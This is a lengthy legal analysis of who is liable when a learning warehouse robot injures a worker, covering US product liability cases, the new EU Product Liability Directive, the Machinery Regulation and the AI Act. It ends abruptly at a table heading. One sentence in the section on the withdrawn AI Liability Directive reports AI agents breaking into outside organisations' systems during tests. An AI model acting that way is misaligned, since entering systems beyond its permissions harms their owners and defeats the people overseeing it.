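A well-designed product can still be defective if its warnings are inadequate. Bloom's ruling in the Southern District of Florida describes fairly precisely what Florida requires. Tesla's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention that ignoring them could lead to serious injury or death. The owner's manual did mention this, but McGee had not read it. That would normally have defeated the failure-to-warn claim, but an expert said the electronic manual was difficult to reach, so a jury could decide whether Tesla was to blame for his not reading it.

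A notice that a robot "improves with experience" would probably fail this test too. A useful warning would explain that the robot may start approaching people faster, that a year of safe behaviour doesn't guarantee safe behaviour after an update, and that a collision could cause serious injury. It would also tell the warehouse what precautions to take, such as checking speeds after each update and keeping people out of certain aisles until that check is done. Workers would need to see the warning where they encounter the robots, since they may never open the manual.

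Manufacturers do not have to warn about obvious dangers, and everyone knows that a moving robot can hit people. Tesla made a similar argument about distracted driving. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious. Likewise, the relevant danger in the warehouse is that a familiar robot may behave differently this month. Under the Restatement, even a good warning does not generally excuse a danger that a reasonable design change would have removed, and a worker whose job is to stand in the aisle can do little to avoid the danger even when warned.

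### Warnings, updates and recalls after the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement requires a seller to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions must be met: the seller knows or should know that its product poses a substantial danger; it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk; it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. A manufacturer of kitchen knives would struggle to meet the second and third conditions because it doesn't know who owns its knives. The warehouse manufacturer could meet them more easily because it has a list of its customers and a connection to every robot.

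The dispute would therefore usually be about what the manufacturer knew or should have known. Complaints are good evidence of that. In January 2026, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the Michigan Court of Appeals let a rider's claim proceed against an e-bike importer that had already received complaints about damaged forks. For a learning robot, near misses in the fleet's data could be similar evidence. If the manufacturer never looked at the data, the worker would have to argue that it should have. Sharkey thinks manufacturers have a duty to keep testing their products and tracking the risks after sale, but her clearest examples are drugs and medical devices. A court is less certain to require a robot manufacturer to study its fleet's data for signs of danger.

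American law does not impose a general duty on sellers to recall or update a product. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and then carried it out carelessly. In 1995 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to require the manufacturer of an industrial press to recall or repair machines it had sold.

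One reason for this position is cost, since fetching old presses from factories across the country, or sending engineers to modify them, could bankrupt a company that had built them properly by the standards of the day. Sending a speed cap to 400 connected robots might take an afternoon. It seems odd for the law to require an email about a dangerous speed but not the update that would correct it, particularly when the manufacturer is already sending updates to make the robots more productive. But a duty to update could require a company to support every robot it had ever sold, and a hurried update can introduce new faults. Until courts change the rule, the worker has a better chance arguing that the month-14 update was defective than that the manufacturer should have sent another one.

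### When the product is no longer what the manufacturer sold

A manufacturer can also argue that someone changed the product substantially after sale and that the change caused the injury. The leading case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980. Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate. The customer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a young worker's hand went through the hole and into the machine. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a third party's alteration that defeated a key safety feature, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. Many other states do consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

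New York softened the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a teenager lost his hand and part of his arm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court decided that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of using a machine without its guard, even when the guard's removal defeats a claim of defective design.

The warehouse manufacturer could argue that its robot had also changed substantially. By month 14, the robot had different settings from when it was sold, and it had developed them from traffic at the customer's site, which the manufacturer neither designed nor controlled. The manufacturer would say that if cutting a hole in a gate breaks the connection between the manufacturer and the injury, 14 months of changes to the robot's behaviour should too.

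The worker's reply is stronger. In *Robinson* a third party disabled a safety feature, but the robot is not a third party and did what its manufacturer built it to do. A tyre also changes after sale, yet its manufacturer can't escape liability when it bursts too early by arguing that driving had changed it. Villasenor adds that manufacturers advertise a product's ability to learn and charge for it, so they should also accept the risk that it learns something harmful. If a court accepted the manufacturer's argument, manufacturers would gain more protection by letting their robots learn more freely.

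The defence is stronger when the customer causes the change. If the warehouse disabled the speed cap or replaced the model with one of its own, the case would closely resemble *Robinson*. But a supervisor who corrected the robot through the normal teaching controls would be making ordinary use of it, even if the lesson was a bad one. The Brookings paper takes the same position, with an exception for users who deliberately sabotage a system. Even then, the company may be liable if it should have made the system harder to sabotage.

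Sharkey finds further support in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 US Supreme Court case. Manufacturers had sold equipment to the Navy without the asbestos parts that others later added, and the court held that they could still have a duty to warn about the asbestos. The case was decided under maritime law, and the duty applied only where the equipment needed the added part. A robot that can't do its job until it has learned from the customer's data is in a similar position.

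### Bills in Congress and the states

The main federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, says the act would classify AI systems as products. That would settle the question that divided the parties in *Holbrook*. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue, and Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says they could do so even for harm that occurred before the bill became law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability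 Claims Against AI Developers* explains that state law would remain in force except where it conflicted with the act.

The bill would not solve the timing problem, because its strict liability claim still depends on the product's condition at sale. It would also limit strict liability where a deployer, a business that uses the AI system, had made a major unauthorised change. That exception does not seem to cover a robot that learns as its manufacturer intended, but it probably would cover a warehouse that replaced the robot's model without permission. The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to Wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

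California has gone further than Congress with a law known as AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The warehouse robot's manufacturer therefore could not avoid liability in California by arguing that the robot had learned the harmful behavior on its own. The manufacturer could still argue that it did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that someone else was partly at fault.

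Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems, including by restricting when courts could award punitive damages against them. It stalled in committee in March 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), but its sponsor could reintroduce it. For now, in most states a worker injured by a learning robot would have to rely on the older rules about defects, warnings and altered machines.

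## How does the EU's new product liability law treat learning?

A worker injured by a learning robot in the EU will soon be able to rely on *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which imposes strict liability for defective products and requires courts to consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products supplied "after" that date, so neither law covered products first supplied on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

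Suppose the manufacturer sells its warehouse robots in January 2027, so the accident in month 14 happens in February 2028. As in the United States, the worker must prove an injury, a defect and a causal link between the two.

### Software as a product

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a movable good. Gerhard Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, recalls that many commentators accepted software as a product if it came on a floppy disk or CD. That theory was little help with downloaded programs. The new directive settles this by naming software as a product, so both the robot and its model qualify.

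The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explain its articles but cannot override them. Under recital 13, the directive covers software whether it runs on the product or on a distant server. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds a free model into a robot it sells is liable for the model's defects.

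As Wagner explains, anyone with a personal injury can claim, including people hurt at work, so the worker does not have to be a consumer. Compensation covers financial losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so if the robot also wrecked a storage rack, the warehouse would need a different legal basis to claim for it.

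### Learning as part of the safety test

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists circumstances for courts to weigh, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale (Article 7(2)(c)). The EU explains in recital 32 that people may legitimately expect a manufacturer to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

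Under the article, learning is only one of the circumstances to consider, and the worker must still show that the robot was not safe enough. The recital is broader and, read alone, seems to make manufacturers pay for every injury that results from learned behaviour. It does mean that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability merely by showing that it never expected the robot to speed up.

Courts will have to decide how safe a learning robot should be. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) describes two tests proposed by Spanish legal scholars. Courts could compare the robot's risk with that of a person doing the same job, or they could consider whether the manufacturer could have avoided the behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative. A robot that injures fewer people than forklift drivers do might pass the first test even if a cheap speed cap would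 have made it safer. The second test fits recital 32 better because it concerns how the manufacturer designed the learning.

It also resembles the American risk-utility test. Wagner thinks courts cannot sensibly judge a design without comparing the costs and benefits of safety measures, and Germany's highest civil court makes that comparison. France's highest court has refused to weigh risks against benefits in cases about medicines. German and French courts could therefore treat the same speed cap differently, at least until the EU's Court of Justice settles the matter.

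Izquierdo Grau would apply the learning factor only to "generative AI", by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. The label is confusing because a generative model can be locked so that it stops learning, and a robot can learn to adjust its speed without generating anything. The wording of Article 7 covers any ability to learn, whatever the technology.

Warnings protect manufacturers less than they sometimes do in America. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that robots may start driving faster would not excuse a missing speed cap.

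Under Recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That would help the worker if all 400 robots had the same flawed learning process, but much less if the danger came from a speed that one robot had learned, because local learning makes robots in the same series differ.

### The moment that counts

Under the 1985 directive, courts judge a product by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer put it into circulation. The new directive keeps this rule unless the manufacturer retains control after the sale, in which case the relevant moment is when the product leaves the manufacturer's control (Article 7(2)(e)).

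Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control of a product when it supplies a component or modifies the product, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through another firm. Recital 19 confirms that this ability is enough to keep a product within the manufacturer's control.

The warehouse manufacturer sends out a new model every month, so it still has control of the robot in month 14, and the court can judge the robot as it was then. Under the EU law, the worker's lawyer can argue that the robot approached people too fast, whereas in the United States the lawyer had to look for a defect that already existed on the day of sale.

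Wagner summarises the principle as "liability follows control". The 1985 rule was based on the assumption that a manufacturer had no control over a product once it left the factory, which wireless updates have made false. According to Izquierdo Grau, Wagner would apply the later date only to software, and would still judge hardware by its condition at sale. This makes sense because a manufacturer can't repair hardware remotely. But if an update makes a robot drive faster and so wears out its brakes early, the worker could blame the update rather than the brakes.

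Under the law's definition, a manufacturer that can send updates still has control of the robot even if it sends none. A better update does not prove that the previous version was defective. Even if the month-15 model notices people sooner, the worker still has to show that the month-14 model was not safe enough.

### Getting the robot's records

The manufacturer may hold all the records needed to explain the accident. Under Article 9, a worker who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose them. The manufacturer may also have to compile its records into new documents, such as a chart of the robot's approach speed each month. If it objects that the scoring rule is a trade secret, the court can restrict who sees the rule.

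The duty to disclose under Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the robot overwrote last month's settings, there may be nothing to disclose. If only the warehouse kept the logs and the worker is suing only the manufacturer, Article 9 does not require the warehouse to disclose them, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Article 10 helps the worker by allowing courts to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the worker suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Under recital 46, leaving out legally required logging counts as violating such a rule. The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and a robot that arrives a little too quickly is a less obvious case. Once the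 worker has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

Article 10(4) contains the most useful presumption for a worker injured by a learning robot. It applies when, even after disclosure, the worker would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. The worker then has to show only that the defect, or the link, is likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of such complexity and adds that an injured person does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

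Suppose the worker cannot tell whether the learned speed or the new model caused the collision, but can show that this robot had doubled its approach speed in a year and that slower robots elsewhere had hit nobody. That evidence could persuade a court that the robot was probably defective, even without identifying the technical cause. The manufacturer could then try to rebut this, for instance by replaying the recording to show that the robot would have hit the worker even at its original speed.

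The presumption will matter most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of certainty. It may change little in Ireland, where a civil claimant generally has to show only that something is more likely than not.

### A robot that learns without its manufacturer

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The 1985 directive had the same defence. Article 11(2) removes it when the defect results from any of the following within the manufacturer's control: related digital services, software including updates, a lack of updates needed for safety, or substantial modifications. Without this exception, the defence might protect the manufacturer of a robot that learned a dangerous habit a year after it was put on the market.

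Fleet learning clearly falls within this exception. The manufacturer trained the month-14 model and sent it out, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the model did not exist at the time of sale. Local learning is harder to classify when each robot has adjusted its own speed and the manufacturer has sent nothing since delivery.

If the robot is still connected, the manufacturer will probably lose anyway. The manufacturer could have sent an update, so the robot remained within its control, and failing to send one may itself defeat the defence. According to recital 51, the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls this a mystery, because a firm that must pay for harm caused by a missing update in effect has a duty to provide it. The position changes if the manufacturer offers the update but the owner does not install it.

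Now suppose the robot works in a building that forbids wireless connections, and the manufacturer has no other way to see what it has learned or to correct it. The manufacturer could argue that the robot moved at a safe speed when supplied and learned the dangerous speed from traffic in the customer's aisles. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to another firm's component being added merely by making that technically possible, and the manufacturer would say that making learning possible is similar.

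Wagner's principle also partly supports the manufacturer. He justifies the later date because wireless networks let manufacturers change products already in use, and this manufacturer has no such network. Izquierdo Grau likewise treats the ability to correct what a product has learned as the crucial condition for liability.

The worker can answer that the manufacturer supplied the software that did the learning. Under recital 50, software counts as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it, and manufacturers are liable for later defects that arise from "updates or upgrades or machine-learning algorithms". The mention of algorithms would add little if manufacturers were liable only for defects from updates. The comparison with recital 18 is also weak, because that recital concerns other firms' components, whereas learning is a feature the manufacturer built and sold.

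Wagner's reasoning also supports the worker's case. He wants manufacturers to bear the cost of accidents because they decide how a product behaves and which safety features it has. The warehouse robot's manufacturer wrote the scoring rule and decided against a speed cap, and it didn't need a wireless connection to do either. If manufacturers could end their liability by cutting the connection, they would also have a reason to sell learning robots that nobody could correct.

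The manufacturer might object that a learned speed is data rather than software. That distinction seems artificial because the number directly determines how the robot moves, and recital 13 treats whole AI systems as software. The objection is stronger for a robot that stores written notes from its users, but the worker could then blame the program for acting on a dangerous note without checking it.

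The worker seems to have the better argument, but Article 11(2) concerns control over the software, while Article 7(2)(e) concerns control over the product. A court could decide that the manufacturer still controlled the software because it had supplied that software, but lost control of the unconnected robot on delivery. The manufacturer would then lose its defence, but the court would still judge the robot's safety as of the day of sale.

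A careful lawyer would therefore also argue, as in the United States, that the learning process was defective from the start. Recital 32 strongly supports this argument, and the later-defect defence does not apply to an original defect. The dispute over control would then decide the case only if the learning process was reasonably designed when the robot was sold but the robot still learned something dangerous.

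### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability through the development risk defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

The defence would probably fail for the warehouse robot, because the scoring rule made faster approaches predictable and a test could have revealed the danger of using an old speed setting with a new model. The defence is more plausible for the loosened storage rack, if no known method could have detected the robot's habit of leaning on it.

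Under the 1985 directive, only scientific knowledge at the time the product entered circulation mattered. Article 11(1)(e) of the new law extends that period to include the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If near misses in month 6 made the danger discoverable, the manufacturer could not rely on what scientists knew at the time of sale.

Countries can exclude this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and Article 18 lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific types of product, on public-interest grounds and without going further than necessary. A government that wanted to exclude the defence for learning robots would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its non-binding opinion.

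### The ten-year limit

An injured person normally has three years to sue after finding out about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. For a robot sold in January 2027, the ten-year limit would normally expire in January 2037, even if the robot had learned a dangerous habit only a month earlier.

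A substantial modification restarts the ten-year liability period. Under recital 40, "the continuous learning of an AI system" can cause such a modification, and the changed product is treated as newly supplied when the change happens. Product safety law defines which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a substantial change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

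A manufacturer that predicted in its risk assessment that the robots would speed up could keep the original ten-year limit, while one that never considered the possibility might face a new ten-year period. It is odd that an injured person could have less time to claim because the manufacturer planned well, though rewarding foresight makes some sense.

Gradual learning also makes it hard to date a substantial modification. If a robot's approach speed rises from 0.5 to 1 metre per second over a year, the increase on any one day may not look substantial, although the total increase does. If every monthly update restarted the time limit, the limit would never expire. Under Recital 58, the original limit stays in place for updates that are not substantial modifications.

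Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed time limit is a poor match for products that keep changing, though he accepts that ten years may be enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars, proposed lifting the limit for harm caused by machine learning unless the manufacturer could prove that the defect was present at sale, but legislators did not adopt the idea.

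### Robots sold before 9 December 2026

The 1985 directive will still apply for years to products that reached the market before the new one took effect. If a warehouse receives 20 robots in November 2026 and 20 more in January 2027, the two groups will fall under different laws, even if all 40 download the same model every month.

| Issue | 1985 directive | New directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Disputed | A product |
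| Date for judging safety | When the product entered circulation | When the manufacturer's control ends, if it kept control |
| Defect that appears after sale | Manufacturer escapes liability if it proves this is probable | Defence fails for software and other causes within the manufacturer's control |
| Access to evidence | Left to national law | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect |
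| Limit on total compensation | States could set one | None |

A worker hurt by one of the older robots would therefore do best to rely on a defect in the original learning process. The worker could also argue that the robot has since become a new product. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), any substantial modification or update after the cut-off date may bring an older product under the new law. That is probably too broad for ordinary updates, given recital 58. The argument is stronger if learning has substantially modified the robot, because under recital 40 it would count as newly supplied at that point.

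The worker might also argue that a model released in 2027 is itself a new product, since software now counts as a product. The manufacturer would reply that the model is only an update to an old robot.

### National laws

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU countries must pass by 9 December 2026. An August 2026 update to Covington (2025) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Hungary was the first, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Covington also lists published bills in Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Other countries may have acted since.

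The German government adopted its bill in December 2025 and aimed to copy the directive closely. The *PLD implementation tracker* describes the new rules on disclosure and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law. According to the tracker, a French member of parliament had asked when the government would present a bill and had not yet received an answer.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The worker may be able to seek compensation from the state for failing to implement the directive, but that would require a second, more difficult lawsuit.

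### The withdrawn rules on fault

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It concerned claims based on fault, such as negligence, and covered businesses that used AI systems as well as those that supplied them. Wagner points out that it would have made existing national claims easier to prove without creating any new right to sue.

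The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if they refused. An injured person who proved that a company had been at fault, and that the AI system's output had led to the harm, could also have asked the court to presume that the fault had influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely. If the warehouse had ignored an instruction to check the robots' speeds after each update, the worker would have had to prove that failure, but might not have had to prove exactly how it led to the robot's fast approach.

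Wagner saw no urgent need for the proposal. He thought it would mainly be useful for harms outside product liability, such as privacy violations and purely financial losses. The new directive already lets the worker claim against the manufacturer for the broken wrist without proving fault. The withdrawn proposal would have been more useful in a claim against the warehouse.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Interest revived in autumn 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm that happens before a system goes on sale.

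The European Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable like the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal, saying they had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

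Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. As the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei told Soares's publication, fines under the AI Act can punish a company without paying the person it harmed. But van Sparrentak's comparison leaves out that the new directive will make a manufacturer liable for a robot's defective software much as it is for a faulty charger. The stronger case for new rules concerns people the directive does not protect. For example, if a prototype robot injured a visitor during a trial, its developer could argue that the robot had not yet been put on the market or into service, and the visitor might then have to prove negligence under national law.

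## How is responsibility divided among manufacturer, integrator, owner and user?

Product liability law concentrates on the manufacturer, but other people can also change a learning robot or fail to stop a dangerous change. An integrator may retrain the robot's model, the owner decides whether to install updates, and workers shape its behavior as they use it. Sometimes the law treats one of these people as the robot's manufacturer. More often they have separate duties, and the defendants argue over who should pay.

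### Becoming a manufacturer by changing the robot

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer of that product. An integrator that retrained the warehouse robots could be strictly liable for defects in machines it did not build. The warehouse company could be liable too if it did the retraining, because the directive also treats a firm that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Either could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the robot that the retraining did not affect.

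The words "outside the manufacturer's control" are hard to apply to connected robots because, under the directive's definition, a manufacturer has control whenever it can supply software updates. Taken literally, this means nobody could ever modify a connected robot outside its manufacturer's control, even by retraining it in secret. It makes more sense to ask who controlled the modification. Recital 39 supports this reading, since it concerns cases where "the modification is made outside the control of the original manufacturer" (Council of the European Union, 2024).

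A manufacturer also controls changes that it authorises or consents to. Under recital 18, even recommending another firm's brand does not amount to consent, so leaving a port on the robot unlocked would not make the manufacturer responsible for what an integrator loads through it. But a manufacturer that sells a retraining service, with instructions and a place to upload the customer's data, has probably authorised the result. If so, it would remain liable for the retrained robot, perhaps alongside the integrator.

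The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the threshold for a substantial modification to a robot. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Many dangerous changes would not meet this last condition. For example, if retraining makes a robot rush at people but restoring the old speed setting would fix this, the modification may not be substantial.

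The integrator might still be strictly liable, because software is a product under the directive and the integrator is arguably the manufacturer of the model it trained. Under recital 36, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a component added without the robot manufacturer's consent, if the component is itself a product. The integrator would reply that it only adjusted someone else's model, and that recital 39 protects businesses whose repairs and other work do not amount to substantial modification. The worker's argument looks stronger if the integrator delivered a new model file than if it changed a few settings.

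Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's safety duties, including a new conformity assessment. Householders who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. Article 17 is stricter for importers and distributors, who are treated as manufacturers if they change a product in such a way that its compliance "might be affected". An integrator that resells robots could therefore take on these duties through a change too small to count as substantial under Article 18.

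Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its "provider", which is roughly the Act's word for manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 25 to specify what help the original provider must give the new one, including technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

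However, the same regulation moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where Article 25 does not apply. The Commission must add several of the Act's requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but the duty to help a new provider is not among them. An integrator that substantially modifies a warehouse robot will therefore have to get it assessed again, but will have no right under these rules to the manufacturer's documentation. Someone who modifies a high-risk surgical robot will have that right from August 2028, because medical devices remain under the main part of the Act.

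The manufacturer may not know that an integrator has retrained its robots. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Act does not appear to require someone who modifies a system to notify the original provider. CERRE is a think tank, and companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or advised the series in which the paper appears. A manufacturer could keep sending monthly models to the retrained robots, and nobody would have tested the combination.

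American law has no general rule that whoever modifies a product takes over the manufacturer's role. Modifying the product matters mainly as a defence for the original seller, as in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, where the customer had cut a hole in a safety gate. The integrator is responsible for its own negligence and for any defective product it supplies.

### Whether teaching a robot modifies it

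Suppose a manufacturer supplies a "good" button for teaching a robot, and a supervisor presses it whenever the robot arrives quickly. American courts would probably treat this as ordinary use. EU law also favours that view, because a manufacturer that provides a teaching button has planned for people to press it. Under Recital 32 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer's risk assessment should cover risks from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. Foreseeable use under the liability directive includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a hurried supervisor teaching the robot badly is at least as easy to foresee.

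But a manufacturer that can foresee customers teaching its robot may not foresee everything they teach it. CERRE describes a retailer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The retailer uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may alter the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same, and CERRE asks regulators to clarify whether such changes count as a substantial modification.

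For robots, a sensible test would be whether what the robot was taught stayed within the purpose and operating limits the manufacturer described. Teaching a delivery robot a quicker route would be ordinary use. Teaching it to carry people, or bypassing its speed limit, would be a change the manufacturer had not planned, and would be a substantial modification if it also met the Machinery Regulation's other conditions.

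This test would let manufacturers influence who is responsible. As CERRE points out, a provider can choose how broadly to describe what its first assessment covers. A broad description spares customers from repeating the assessment but leaves the manufacturer responsible for more of what customers teach the robot. A narrow one shifts the burden to customers, who may never have read it. Manufacturers should therefore have to build important limits into the software, since a tired supervisor can easily ignore a limit that appears only in the manual.

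Many small changes from learning can also add up to a large one. CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic checks of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra cost. A warehouse could run a similar check by comparing each robot's current approach speed with its approach speed when it was delivered.

### What owners and employers must do

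An owner who only uses a robot is not liable under the EU directive, so a worker who wants to sue the warehouse must rely on national law. A separate 2009 EU directive requires employers to keep work equipment safe throughout its use and to have a competent person inspect it after events that could make it dangerous, such as modification work. It is unclear whether a new model counts as one, but a warehouse that measured its robots' speeds after every update would probably have noticed the faster approach before month 14.

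The consequences of neglecting these duties vary by country. A Dutch employer must generally compensate an injured employee unless it proves it took proper care. In Germany, public accident insurance compensates the employee, who can sue the employer only in narrow circumstances such as deliberate injury. The insurer may then be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer, because Article 5(2) of the European Union's liability directive allows claims by those who have taken over an injured person's rights.

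Workers' compensation in the United States resembles the German system. Most states require employers to carry insurance that pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages, commonly two-thirds, regardless of fault. In return, the employee generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. A warehouse that ignored ten update notices would usually keep this protection, because the main exception is for deliberate injury and courts interpret it narrowly. Workers' compensation does not cover pain and suffering, so an employee who wants full compensation has to sue someone else, such as the manufacturer or integrator. The protection applies only to claims by employees, so a visiting delivery driver could still sue the warehouse.

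A learning robot could test Ohio's exception for deliberate injury. If an employer deliberately removes an equipment safety guard and someone is hurt as a direct result, the law presumes that the employer intended the injury. The state's supreme court has limited "guard" to devices that shield the operator from a dangerous part of the machine. A lawyer could argue that a software speed cap serves the same purpose, but a court might not count a setting as a guard.

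Owners sometimes have good reason to refuse updates. Retraining can make a robot worse, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* found when few robots contributed data. Manufacturers may also combine a safety fix with changes meant to increase output, which makes it hard for an owner to accept one without the other. A manufacturer has a stronger case for blaming an owner who refused an update if it offered the safety fix separately and explained what could happen without it.

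### Dividing the bill

Suppose the worker's losses total €200,000, and a court considers the manufacturer 60% responsible and the integrator 40%. If both are liable under the European Union's directive, Article 12 lets the worker collect the full €200,000 from either. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The worker does not have to wait for that dispute to end, and can still recover everything if one company is bankrupt.

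Article 13 protects the worker in a similar way when someone who is not liable under the directive contributed to the accident. If the warehouse was 40% responsible for the accident because it ignored the robots' rising speed, the manufacturer would still owe the worker the full amount. Germany may be an exception. When accident insurance law protects an employer from liability, German courts usually subtract the employer's share from what another responsible party owes. It is unclear whether Article 13 allows this.

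Many American states have largely replaced joint liability with several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. That is why Tesla owed only part of the compensation in *Benavides*. Florida and some other states also let juries assign a share to an employer whom the employee cannot sue. If the losses were $200,000 and the jury considered the warehouse 40% responsible, the worker would get $120,000 from the manufacturer and nothing from the warehouse beyond workers' compensation. The worker might also have to repay the workers' compensation insurer out of the $120,000.

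A manufacturer that does have to pay the whole amount often cannot recover any of it from the employer. New York allows such claims only if the worker's injury is on a list of "grave" injuries, which would not normally include a broken wrist, or if the employer had agreed in writing to cover the manufacturer's losses. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to include that promise in their sales contracts.

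EU law also lets companies divide the cost among themselves by contract, but Article 15 of the directive bars them from limiting what they owe the injured person this way. To protect start-ups, the directive allows a manufacturer to give up its right to recover money from a small company that supplied defective software. A small company that trained a dangerous model could therefore end up paying nothing, although the injured person could still sue it.

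Robots often come from abroad, and a worker in Spain may struggle to sue a manufacturer in China. Under Article 8, the worker can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the worker cannot identify any of these companies, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

A worker's own carelessness can reduce the award under both systems and, in the EU, can eliminate it. Someone who stepped into an aisle knowing that the robots had become faster might receive less. A few American states still bar negligence claims if the injured person was even slightly at fault. Under the EU directive, colleagues who taught the robot to hurry are third parties, so their behaviour would not reduce the injured worker's award.

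### Four versions of the warehouse accident

Who pays depends on why the robot learned to approach faster. The table covers claims beyond workers' compensation, which would normally pay an American employee in every case.

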